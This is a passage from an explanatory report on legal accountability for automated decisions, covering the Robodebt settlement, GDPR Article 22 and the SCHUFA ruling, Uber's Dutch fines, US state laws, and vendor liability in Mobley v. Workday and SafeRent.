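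Recipients also had to show that the state was liable for what these people did, and they had two arguments. The first was vicarious liability, under which an employer is generally liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. The officials were running a debt programme for the government's benefit. The second was that the court could treat the officials' acts as the government's own, because ministers and Cabinet had authorised or later accepted them. Beach thought that once recipients had proved the tort, it would have been "smooth sailing" to hold the government liable on either argument. They could then collect compensation from the state rather than from individuals who could never have paid it.

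He also thought the case for misfeasance was stronger from 2017, when the problems were well known. But he was deciding whether the settlement was fair, and could rely on the Royal Commission's report without hearing the officials defend themselves. The parties had reached the settlement after mediation in July 2025, and he approved it on 23 June 2026. The misfeasance claim never went to trial, so no court has found that any of the five officials committed misfeasance.

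### Who gets paid

The government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million on top of the 2021 settlement. Of this, A$475 million is for compensation, up to A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for running the payment scheme. What people can claim depends on what happened to their debt.

| Category | Who is in it | Fixed payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People whose debts came partly or wholly from averaging, but who paid nothing | A$1,000 if they can show a loss |
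| 2 | People whose debts came wholly from averaging and who paid some or all of them | A$1,750 |
| 3(a) | People who had paid more than they owed after a recalculation without averaging | A$1,750 |
| 3(b) | People who had paid no more than they owed after such a recalculation | A$1,000 if they can show a loss |
| 4 | People whose debts came from income details they supplied after a letter | None |
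| 5 | People with a psychiatric illness caused by the death of someone close to them, where an averaged debt contributed to the death | None, but they can seek an individual assessment |

If Nina had paid her false debt in full, she would be in category 2 and could take A$1,750 on top of her A$4,550 refund. Like anyone in categories 1 to 3, she could instead ask for an individual assessment of her losses. Assessed compensation can include up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness and up to A$20,000 for certain other non-financial harm. It can also cover financial losses and aggravated damages, which have no cap.

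One objector pointed out that many people had been too poor to see a doctor at the time, or unable to keep records, so they would struggle to prove how the debts had harmed them. The settlement therefore repeats some of the burden that made Robodebt so harmful, although people in categories 2 and 3(a) can take a fixed payment without proof. People in category 4 receive nothing because the department used their real income to calculate what they owed, even though they also had to do the department's checking for it.

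About 125,000 people stand to benefit from the compensation, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. The litigation funder had asked for A$71.25 million of it, and Beach allowed A$35 million. That leaves an average of about A$3,500 per person, though some will receive much more than others. Caulfield (2026) reports in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* that the funder has since appealed.

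The administrators expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to start paying individual assessments in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. On that schedule, some people will have waited more than a decade since the scheme began. In September 2026, Parliament passed a bill to protect the payments, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). Without it, compensation for a wrongly calculated benefit could have reduced the recipient's next benefit.

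Robodebt has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). That figure is close to the sum of the two settlements and all the debts claimed, so it probably includes about A$1 billion in debts that the government cancelled without collecting, as well as A$751 million in refunds of money that was not the government's. If so, taxpayers are paying about A$660 million for the harm and the legal and administrative costs of a scheme that was part of a budget package meant to save A$1.7 billion.

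### Software, law or people?

Robodebt's software correctly divided annual pay by the number of fortnights, and a clerk with a calculator would also have billed Nina for A$4,550. Before 2015, staff had sometimes averaged income in this way when they could find no better evidence. Automation contributed to the scale of the harm by making it cheap to do this to hundreds of thousands of people, and dropping the manual checks removed the staff who were best placed to notice the mistakes. A more transparent program would have made little difference, because officials already understood the formula.

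Making the scheme lawful would not have made it accurate, although others may see the failure as mainly legal. The law did matter, because it gave people grounds to recover their money. But if Parliament had authorised averaging in 2015, as Social Services' first advice implied it would have to, Nina would still have received a bill for an overpayment she never got, and would have had much less chance of a refund. A debate in Parliament might have exposed the problem, which is a good reason to be angry that Cabinet's papers left averaging out.

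The inquiries disagree about how badly the officials and ministers behaved. The Royal Commissioner described dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report*. The National Anti-Corruption Commission agreed there had been serious maladministration, but found less dishonesty. Some of the scheme's designers honestly believed that it did nothing new, because staff had averaged income before as a last resort. The deputy commissioner suspected that even Withnell may have believed this, in which case he was lying about a scheme he thought was lawful. She also quoted Murphy's remark that a "stuff up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy, although he made it before the Royal Commission had uncovered most of the evidence.

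The two bodies disagree most sharply about Morrison. The Royal Commission found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he knew his department had said the law must change and did not ask why it no longer thought so. The National Anti-Corruption Commission replied that a minister with 51 proposals has to rely on his officials, and that they would probably have reassured him if he had asked. His need to rely on officials is a good reason not to call him corrupt, but the likelihood that they would have reassured him is a weaker defence of his judgment. To reassure him, they would have had to say either that the scheme no longer used averaging, which was false, or that averaging was lawful after all, which an independent lawyer could have checked.

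The government said in its formal response to the inquiry, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, that former ministers bore ultimate responsibility. It had an interest in saying so, since those ministers belonged to the rival party. But the evidence supports blaming the people in charge more than the software or the law. Managers set a rushed timetable, pressed their staff to meet it and left the department's lawyers out of the design, while ministers demanded savings and kept the scheme going after its faults were public. Most of these decisions did not require corruption.

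The National Anti-Corruption Commission thinks the best way to prevent a repeat is to require an independent legal opinion with any similar budget proposal. That would probably have stopped Robodebt in 2015, at least until Parliament changed the law. But officials needed to compare averages with real payslips to learn how many of the debts would be false. They already had the results of manual checks that had resolved about a quarter of the mismatches in the recipient's favour.

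## When does the law treat a decision as automated?

HMRC's denial that it used automated decision-making could matter legally, because many protections against software apply only above some threshold. In several laws, the threshold is that no person was involved in the decision.

An institution can stay below such a threshold cheaply. Ruth's agency pays its reviewers £30 an hour, so a four-minute review costs £2. For £115,000, the agency can have somebody look at all 57,500 flagged files and then say that people make its decisions, even though those reviewers leave 29,700 honest claimants without their payments.

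### Article 22

The best-known threshold is in Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that meets two conditions:

- The decision rests "solely" on automated processing. This includes profiling, which means using someone's data to assess or predict something about them.
- It has a legal effect on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

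Stopping Ruth's benefit has a legal effect, because it changes what the state pays her. The GDPR's preamble also gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruiting without any human intervention. Choosing which advert to show Ruth would not normally count.

An institution may take such a decision under three exceptions: if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the institution must at least let the person give their side, contest the result and have a human intervene. The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as health records. A benefits agency would normally need authorisation in law, since claimants have no contract with it and can hardly refuse consent if they need the money.

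Most disputes about partly automated decisions concern the word "solely" in Article 22. European regulators agreed in 2018 that an institution cannot avoid the article by inventing a human role. A human reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result, and should consider all the relevant data. In March 2025 the Dutch data protection authority consulted on more detailed guidance. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, reports that under the draft, reviewers should have this authority and use it when a case warrants it.

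Ruth's reviewer has the authority and opens her file, but he cannot check her hours in four minutes and doesn't know how often flags are wrong. A court could reasonably decide either way on whether the decision was automated.

### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores and sells them to lenders and other businesses. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that only the lenders made decisions.

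In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU rejected this argument. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The Court read "decision" broadly and relied on the German court's finding that a poor score almost always led lenders to refuse a consumer's loan application. It was also worried that counting only the lender's refusal would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would owe the applicant nothing under Article 22 and the lender could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

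The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition, so an institution must comply even if nobody objects. This helps people who don't know about the right. PPC Land describes a survey by the Dutch authority in which nearly two in five residents did not know they could ask for human intervention.

After SCHUFA, two companies cannot avoid Article 22 just by having one calculate a score and the other sign the refusal. But the Court did not say what percentage counts as "strongly". At Ruth's agency, reviewers uphold 37,700 of the 57,500 flags, or about 66%, well below "almost all". Even a higher percentage would not show that the decisions were automated, since careful reviewers also seldom overrule an accurate system.

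It is also unclear how far the reasoning applies within a single institution. Ruth's agency both runs the model and stops the payment, so the gap that worried the Court is smaller. Her lawyer could answer that a flag determines the outcome just as much when the reviewer works for the same agency. The ruling does not settle what happens when a score only sends someone for closer scrutiny, as the Home Office's visa tool did.

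### Uber's deactivated drivers

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to the CNIL, the French data protection regulator, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. It added to the complaint in 2021. The Dutch data protection authority took over the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. It fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in July 2024 for transferring data outside the EU, according to the CNIL's account of the case, *Automated decisions* (2026).

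The part of the complaint about automated decisions took longest to resolve. In a decision dated 17 August 2026, the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over events between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the authority found that Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud or when customers' ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated them if the ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were deactivated. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions.

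According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the suspected frauds included taking needless detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Software can measure a detour, but it may lack data on the cause, such as a burst water main.

Uber disputes the findings. It told Sterling that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that a person reviewed any permanent deactivation for fraud, and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. But Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, reports Uber saying that it "no longer" permanently deactivates accounts through automated systems alone, which would come close to admitting that it once did. Sterling's version is probably more reliable, because Gore-Langton takes Uber's main statement from Reuters, the agency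 Sterling wrote for.

Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That number covers one year and leaves out everyone suspended on suspicion of fraud. The Dutch authority has not published a total, according to PPC Land, so it is hard to say how many drivers lost income. The authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025. The fine is about 1.85% of that turnover, and the maximum is 4%.

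By 8 October 2026 Uber had stopped the violations and appealed, and no court had given a final judgment. A Swiss digital rights group, PersonalData.io, is preparing a class action seeking compensation for drivers.

If the authority's facts are right, the question of human involvement was easy in this case. The CNIL describes a "complete absence of human intervention", so even if the authority wins on appeal, the ruling would not settle how much intervention is enough. An earlier Dutch case addresses that question more directly. Drivers from the UK and Portugal sued Uber after it deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber answered that specialist staff in Kraków had reviewed each case, and a district court accepted this in 2021. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed and found that the staff's part had been little more than symbolic. Among other things, Uber had not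 shown the staff's qualifications, and nobody had spoken to the drivers.

Ruth's reviewer does not speak to her either, so the appeal judgment is probably her best argument that the agency's decision was solely automated.

### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. The new text would turn the individual's right into a list of conditions under which institutions may decide automatically. It would also loosen the contract exception. A driver can currently argue that automated suspension is not "necessary" for his contract because an employee could have made the decision, but that argument would fail under the proposal.

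Uber would have had a better defence under this wording, but it would still have had to show that automatically suspending drivers was in some sense necessary. It would also have had to offer them human intervention and a chance to contest the result, and it would still have been at fault for how it informed them.

The EU's national governments, negotiating through the Council, accepted only part of this. In March, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early Council text that seemed to leave the structure of Article 22 unchanged (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The Council's May draft (Council of the EU, 2026) amended the article again. It kept the individual's right but also appears to have kept the looser contract exception, which would let a company decide by software even if a person was available to decide.

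EU governments agreed a negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament can start once the Parliament has its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Members of the Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR changes, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a site that scores the amendments by their effect on privacy. For now, the existing Article 22 applies.

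The change would matter far more to drivers, borrowers and job applicants than to Ruth. Her agency relies on legislation, not a contract, and the May draft left the exception for legislation mostly unchanged.

### Britain's version

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new provisions, which took effect in February 2026, define a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations describing cases that do or do not count as solely automated.

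The UK regulator says in its guidance on AI, written under the older law, that reviewers should weigh and interpret the system's recommendation, consider all the available data and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to reject it. By that standard, suspending a payment by hand does not show that anyone considered whether to suspend it.

The British definition is arguably clearer than the EU's, but whether a decision meets it matters less. A British institution may now take most significant decisions automatically on any of the usual legal grounds, with tighter limits mainly where it uses sensitive data. It must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. An EU institution can take such decisions automatically only under one of three exceptions. Critics can fairly call the British law weaker,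 but it may also give institutions less reason to employ a token human reviewer.

### Colorado and California

Colorado's legislature took a different approach in 2024. Its AI Act covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, such as one about a job, a loan, housing, insurance, health care or an essential government service. A system could qualify if it helped make the decision and could change the outcome, even if a person carefully reviewed the decision.

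Businesses objected to the cost, and legislators postponed the Act, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The replacement, which applies from January 2027, imposes lighter duties on companies but keeps the same general approach. It covers technology that materially influences a consequential decision, which means roughly that the output affects the result and is more than a trivial factor. People who receive an adverse decision can get an explanation, correct wrong data and ask for human review.

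California's privacy regulator moved the other way. Early drafts of its rules on automated decision-making technology covered software that was a key factor in a human decision. The final rules, approved in September 2025, cover only software that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must meet three requirements:

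1. She knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
2. She analyses the output and any other relevant information.
3. She has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

These requirements are more specific than anything in Article 22, and Ruth's reviewer might well fail the first. From January 2027, companies must give notice before they use the technology, let people opt out in many cases, and provide information on request. The rules apply only to businesses, and only to decisions about credit, housing, education, work and health care, so a rejected tenant could use them but a benefits claimant could not.

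### When a letter is not a decision

Too little human involvement can also leave a person with no legal decision. In 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent a taxpayer called Pintarich a computer-generated letter offering to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest. He paid it, but the office then asked for more interest, explaining that an officer had entered figures into a template and had never decided to waive the rest.

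Two of the three judges who heard Pintarich's appeal in the Full Federal Court in 2018 agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision normally requires a person to reach a conclusion by a mental process and then express it. In this case the office had expressed a conclusion that nobody had reached, so there was no decision for Pintarich to hold it to. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the law's idea of a decision had to change as machines took over more of the work, and that an agency should not be able to disown what it had told someone it had decided.

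Kerr's view seems fairer to the person who receives the letter, since Pintarich could not tell whether anyone had thought about it. Under the majority's reasoning, an agency might also benefit from paying too little attention to its own letters. Parliaments can prevent this result by statute. Australian social security law, for instance, treats a computer's decision as one made by the head of the department.

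### One false flag under each test

Suppose Ruth's agency could be moved from one jurisdiction to another, and each jurisdiction's law covered it. In each one, the case is wrongly flagged, a reviewer with the power to override the flag spends four minutes on it, and the agency stops the payment.

| Test | Is it met? | What follows if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22: solely automated, with a significant effect | Uncertain. He could override the flag but barely examined it | The agency needs a law that authorises the decision and safeguards her |
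| SCHUFA: someone draws strongly on a score | Uncertain. About two in three flags lead to a stopped payment | The flag itself falls under Article 22 |
| UK: no meaningful human involvement | Uncertain, for much the same reasons as Article 22 | Information, representations, human intervention and a way to contest |
| Colorado from 2027: software materially influences the decision | Very probably. Nobody would have opened her file without the flag | An explanation, correction of wrong data and human review |
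| California: no qualified human involvement | Quite likely, if he cannot interpret the flag | Notice, information and often an opt-out |
| Pintarich: a person reaches a conclusion and expresses it | Yes. He concluded that the payment should stop | There is a decision for a court to review |

If the law did not treat the decision about Ruth as automated, she could still use the ordinary benefits appeal, and the agency would still have to keep accurate data about her and obey discrimination law.

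The uncertain answers depend on facts that Ruth cannot know, such as whether the reviewer spent four minutes or forty, what was on his screen and how often he overrides a flag. The GDPR requires the institution to show that it complied, but a regulator usually asks only after somebody complains. Uber's drivers needed a human rights organisation and two national regulators, and the fine came six years after the complaint. Under Colorado's test, by contrast, Ruth would mostly need to show that the system had flagged her and that her payment stopped as a result.

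### Human involvement or stakes?

Laws whose protections depend on whether a person was involved address a real danger. Nobody can stop a decision that nobody sees, and these laws encourage institutions to employ someone who might. Even the hurried reviewers at Ruth's agency spare 19,800 of the 49,500 claimants who are falsely flagged. Without reviewers, all 49,500 would lose their payments, though they could ask for human intervention. That right would help as many people as the reviewers do only if 40% of these claimants used it and won. If only about three in five knew about it, as in the Dutch survey, two-thirds of those who knew would have to use it and win. They would also go without the money while they waited.

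Routine review may protect more people than a right they have to claim, but that is a poor reason to take the right away from the 29,700 honest people whom the reviewers miss. They have lost as much as they would have if software had acted alone, and an inattentive reviewer has made it harder for them to show that, in effect, it did. The threshold works best against institutions that did not add a reviewer at all, as the Dutch authority says of Uber.

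A threshold based on the stakes avoids this problem, because Ruth's rent is just as important when the institution hires a reviewer. The EU AI Act also sorts systems largely by their use. The main objection is that such laws can cover too much. Almost every lender and employer uses some software, and a small landlord who sorts applications in a spreadsheet could face duties meant for a national screening company. Lists of important decisions can also leave odd gaps, such as insurance, which is on Colorado's list but not California's.

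Besides high stakes, these laws require some link between the software and the result. An institution could argue that its reviewer would have reached the same conclusion without the software, much as the Wisconsin Supreme Court reasoned about the judge who saw a COMPAS score. That argument is weak for a flag, which determines whose file gets opened, but stronger for a score that a judge reads alongside the other information in a case.

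On balance, the stakes of a decision are a better basis than human involvement for the protections everyone needs, such as notice and a way to contest the result. A person who loses her income needs these whether a model, a clerk or both made the mistake. Human involvement is more useful for deciding which systems to forbid, or which need a person to act before the harm occurs. The institution should then have to prove that its reviewers can catch mistakes, because only it has the records to do so.

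## How is responsibility split between the user and the maker of a system?

An institution that has to prove its reviewers can catch mistakes may lack some of the evidence, because another company often built and tested the software. Ruth's agency can count how many flags its reviewers overturn, but the vendor knows which past cases the model was trained on, and perhaps whether other customers have had the same problem.

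### The supply chain

The vendor may depend on other companies too. Suppose claimants upload their payslips to the agency. A large AI company developed the model that reads them, and the vendor built its fraud model around that reader. A consultancy, called an integrator, then connected these parts to each other and to the agency's databases.

| | Data | Thresholds | Updates | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
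| Model developer | What the payslip reader learned from | Usually none | Can change or withdraw the reader | Its own tests |
| Vendor | The past fraud cases | Sets the default | Releases new versions | Accuracy tests, complaints from all its customers |
| Integrator | How the agency's records reach the model | Enters the agency's choice | Repairs connections after a change | Error logs |
| Institution | Claimants' files | Makes the final choice | May test a new version, or just accept it | Reviews, complaints and appeals |

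Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh call this an algorithmic supply chain in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023), meaning several organisations, linked by the data that flows between them, that together produce what the system does. A company that supplies car parts has mostly finished its work when it ships them, but a company that runs a model as an online service is involved every time somebody uses it. Cobbe, Veale and Singh also describe an "accountability horizon", the point in the chain beyond which an organisation cannot see. Ruth's agency can see its vendor and perhaps the AI company behind it, but probably not the firm that labelled the AI company's training data.

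A fault can also come from a combination of parts. Suppose the AI company updates its reader, which starts to put some night shifts in the wrong week. Most customers would hardly notice, but the vendor's model treats irregular hours as a sign of fraud, so it begins to flag more warehouse workers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that such a risk may not appear until somebody uses the system, and that suppliers often keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. Public bodies can surprise each other in the same way, as HMRC found with the Home Office's longer search window.

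Investigators may first have to work out who was involved. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), researchers have written much about AI supply chains in theory but documented relatively few of the actual relationships between organisations.

### What contracts can move

Software contracts commonly cap what the vendor must pay if something goes wrong, often at about a year's fees. If the agency pays £200,000 a year and a faulty update costs it £1 million in compensation, under such a cap it must cover the other £800,000 itself. The contract can also include an indemnity, in which one party promises to cover the other's losses. A vendor may indemnify a large customer but require an indemnity from a small one. If the party that gave the indemnity cannot pay in full, the other is left with the remaining losses.

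Ruth didn't sign the contract, so it doesn't bind her. It determines whether the agency or the vendor bears the financial loss, but it can't cancel what the agency owes her.

Confidentiality clauses can do more damage to her case, because they hide facts. Vendors have some honest reasons for secrecy, since a rival could copy the model and people committing fraud could learn which patterns to avoid. But secrecy can also prevent the institution from checking its own decisions. Houston's school district rated teachers with a vendor's statistical model and used the ratings to help decide whom to dismiss. The vendor kept its method secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could verify a score. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial. He reasoned that the vendor could keep its trade secrets, but if that made fair procedure impossible, the remedy was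 to overturn the district's policy of using secret scores. The district later settled.

That seems the right way to treat trade secrets in general, since a vendor may refuse to disclose its method and an institution may refuse to buy. The institution has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract, when it can demand test results, access to records and notice of updates.

### Why the institution still answers

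An institution can delegate decision-making, but it generally remains responsible for the decisions. American employers cannot avoid discrimination law by outsourcing their hiring, as a federal court repeated in the Workday case described below. Public law in many countries similarly allows an official to take advice on a decision that a statute assigns to her, but requires her to make the decision herself. Since October 2026, Connecticut employment law has barred employers from defending themselves against a discrimination claim by pointing to their use of automated technology, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

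The rule is fair because the agency chose the system and gets the savings. It is also practical because Ruth deals only with the agency. If the agency could send her to the vendor, and the vendor could send her to the AI company, finding the faulty update would take much longer than her landlord would be willing to wait.

The vendor can still bear some of the liability when the agency remains responsible to Ruth. The agency can pay her first and then recover some or all of the money from the vendor. EU data protection law works this way when several organisations are responsible for the same damage. Each is liable to the injured person for the whole amount, and whichever one pays can claim the others' shares from them.

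### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

The companies and the agency still need a rule for dividing the cost among themselves. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that, as far as fairness allows, the law should make whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply pay for it, because this gives that party a reason to avoid the next one.

Suppose 50 institutions use the vendor's system, and the misplaced night shifts affect all of them. The vendor can fix the fault for £100,000, or each institution can spend £10,000 checking its own payslips, for a total of £500,000. Either would prevent all the harm.

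| Who is liable | If the fault would cost each institution's claimants £6,000 | If it would cost them £20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Nobody checks, and claimants suffer £300,000 of harm | All 50 check, for £500,000 |
| Vendor | The vendor fixes it for £100,000 | The vendor fixes it for £100,000 |

If five institutions are each liable for harm from the same system, none will spend £10,000 to prevent harm that costs it £6,000. Each decision is sensible, but the result is £30,000 of harm that a single £10,000 fix would have prevented. If the harm costs each institution more than £10,000, each will pay for its own fix, and together they will spend £50,000 when £10,000 would have been enough.

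In theory, the 50 institutions using the system could stay liable and each pay the vendor £2,000 for the fix. But each would prefer the others to pay, and they may not know who the others are. If the vendor were liable instead, it could cover the fix by adding £2,000 to each institution's bill.

Suppose the payslip reader works properly and only Ruth's agency has a problem. To meet a savings target, the deputy director loosens the threshold until the system flags 10% of honest claimants, up from 5%. This creates another 49,500 false flags. If reviewers still clear 40% of them, the agency wrongly stops another 29,700 payments. At a loss of £100 each, this costs claimants £2.97 million.

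The vendor could spend £100,000 improving the payslip reader without preventing any of these mistakes. The agency could have tested the new setting on old cases for £10,000, so it should pay for them. If the vendor had to pay, the agency would keep the savings from a looser threshold without paying for the mistakes that came with it. The vendor might still owe a share if its manual described the setting only as a way to catch more fraud, because adding a sentence warning about false flags would have cost almost nothing.

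Calabresi's argument is harder to apply to real disputes than to invented numbers, because courts seldom know what prevention would have cost and a small vendor may go bankrupt before it pays. The argument also shouldn't decide whether Ruth gets any money, since she lost just as much even if prevention was too expensive for everybody. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* suggests allocating responsibility by what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. This is less precise than comparing two prices, but it would assign some responsibility to a company that knew about the misplaced shifts and said nothing.

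### What Derek Mobley alleges

*Mobley v. Workday* may determine how far American discrimination law applies to software vendors. The rulings so far concern which claims may proceed and who may be told about them, not whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), he alleges that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and been rejected for all of them. One was at Hewlett Packard, where he was already doing a similar job on contract. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. His CV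 names Morehouse College, a historically Black college. He also says that some applications required personality tests on which people with depression are likely to do worse.

A rejection in the middle of the night is decent evidence of automation, but not of discrimination, since a simple filter for a missing qualification can also reject people at night. The long run of rejections is also weaker evidence than it looks. According to figures from the plaintiffs that Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) cites in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. At those odds, about 1 in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time by chance, and the real share is probably higher because some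 applicants have worse odds than others. To win, the plaintiffs will need to compare how the software treated different groups.

### The vendor as the employer's agent

Federal discrimination law covers employers, and Workday said it was only a software vendor. Mobley's lawyers argued that it could be liable as an employment agency, as an indirect employer or as an agent of the employers that used its software. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the employment agency argument because Mobley had not shown that Workday found candidates for employers. But she accepted that Workday might be an agent. The statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of one, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers let its software reject some candidates and advance others.

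The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces these laws, had supported this theory. According to *Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers*, the commission argued that a vendor is an agent if the employer gives it significant authority, which the employer may do by relying on the results of a selection procedure that the vendor runs.

JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024) reports that Lin also explained a limit of the theory. If an employer used a spreadsheet to sort people by date of birth and then discarded everybody over 40, the company that made the spreadsheet would not be an agent, because the employer chose whom to reject. The employer in this example resembles the agency that loosens its own threshold.

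To show why agents should be liable, Lin asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers don't know, so they haven't discriminated intentionally, and if the vendor is exempt, nobody is liable for the intentional discrimination. This is a good argument for covering vendors, but it is weaker in Mobley's own case because Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. His surviving claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice excludes many more people from a protected group. An employer can be liable for disparate impact without knowing about it, so applicants could in principle sue the employers. But they would have to sue each employer separately, while Workday can change the software for all of them.

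### From 15,000 people to a hearing in March

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action, a joint lawsuit that people must opt into. It covered people aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday since September 2020 and been denied a recommendation. Workday objected that its software does not recommend applicants. It said one tool, Candidate Skills Match, compares a CV with the job posting and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin saw no reason not to consider this a way of assessing applicants, and noted that Workday's website mentioned job recommendations.

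The standard for preliminary certification is only a little stricter than asking whether the allegations are plausible. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) explains that the only consequence was that the court would have people notified of the case. There were many people to notify, since Workday said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, according to the law firm Proskauer.

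Lin made several further rulings in 2026:

- On 6 March she held that the federal age law lets job applicants, and not just employees, claim disparate impact. She dismissed some claims under California law and one plaintiff's disability claim, but allowed the plaintiffs to correct them, as HR Dive (2026) reported. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, thought that the order changed very little.
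- On 22 June she let the corrected claims proceed. California law could protect applicants elsewhere because Workday had allegedly acted from its headquarters in the state. The plaintiffs could also argue that the software treats gaps in employment as a sign of illness, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.
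- In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately against the ruling on age, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

In September the plaintiffs asked the judge to certify class actions for race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that a court would have to examine each job separately, because each customer switches the features on and configures them, and recruiters decide whom to reject. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000. It adds that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from both the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and the nearly 500 that had not.

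If Workday is right about the facts, the last argument is a serious problem for the individual plaintiffs. But it does not show that the features treat older people fairly, because nearly everyone who applies for hundreds of jobs gets mostly rejections and silence. A better test would compare how older and younger applicants fare at the same employers with the features on and off. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, however, and Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include it. Similar gaps can arise beyond this lawsuit, because employers and vendors can divide the records between them so that neither has all that an applicant needs to prove her case.

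Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins them, the plaintiffs can still pursue their own claims, but few people can afford to sue a software company over a job they might not have got anyway.

### SafeRent

Another American case against a vendor, SafeRent, ended in a settlement. SafeRent sells landlords scores for prospective tenants. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, had a housing voucher that would have paid much of her rent, but a landlord turned her down after SafeRent gave her a low score. She and other applicants argued that the scores put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage because they relied on credit history and ignored vouchers.

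In 2023 a federal judge allowed housing discrimination claims against SafeRent to proceed, although the company was not the landlord. SafeRent denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay about $2.3 million, and a court approved the settlement in November 2024. The company also agreed to stop scoring voucher holders for five years unless an independent body had validated the score for use with them. Like *Mobley*, the case produced no ruling on whether the software discriminated. The practical advantage of suing a vendor like SafeRent is that one change to its product can help applicants to many landlords.

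### Providers and deployers in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act assigns duties before anything goes wrong. It lists high-risk uses of AI, including hiring, credit scoring, life and health insurance, and decisions on essential public benefits. It exempts systems that only do preparatory work for a human decision, unless they profile people. Ruth's fraud flag profiles people, so its vendor could not claim the exemption.

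| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | What it would mean for Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, notice automation bias and override it | Reviewers can learn how often flags are wrong |
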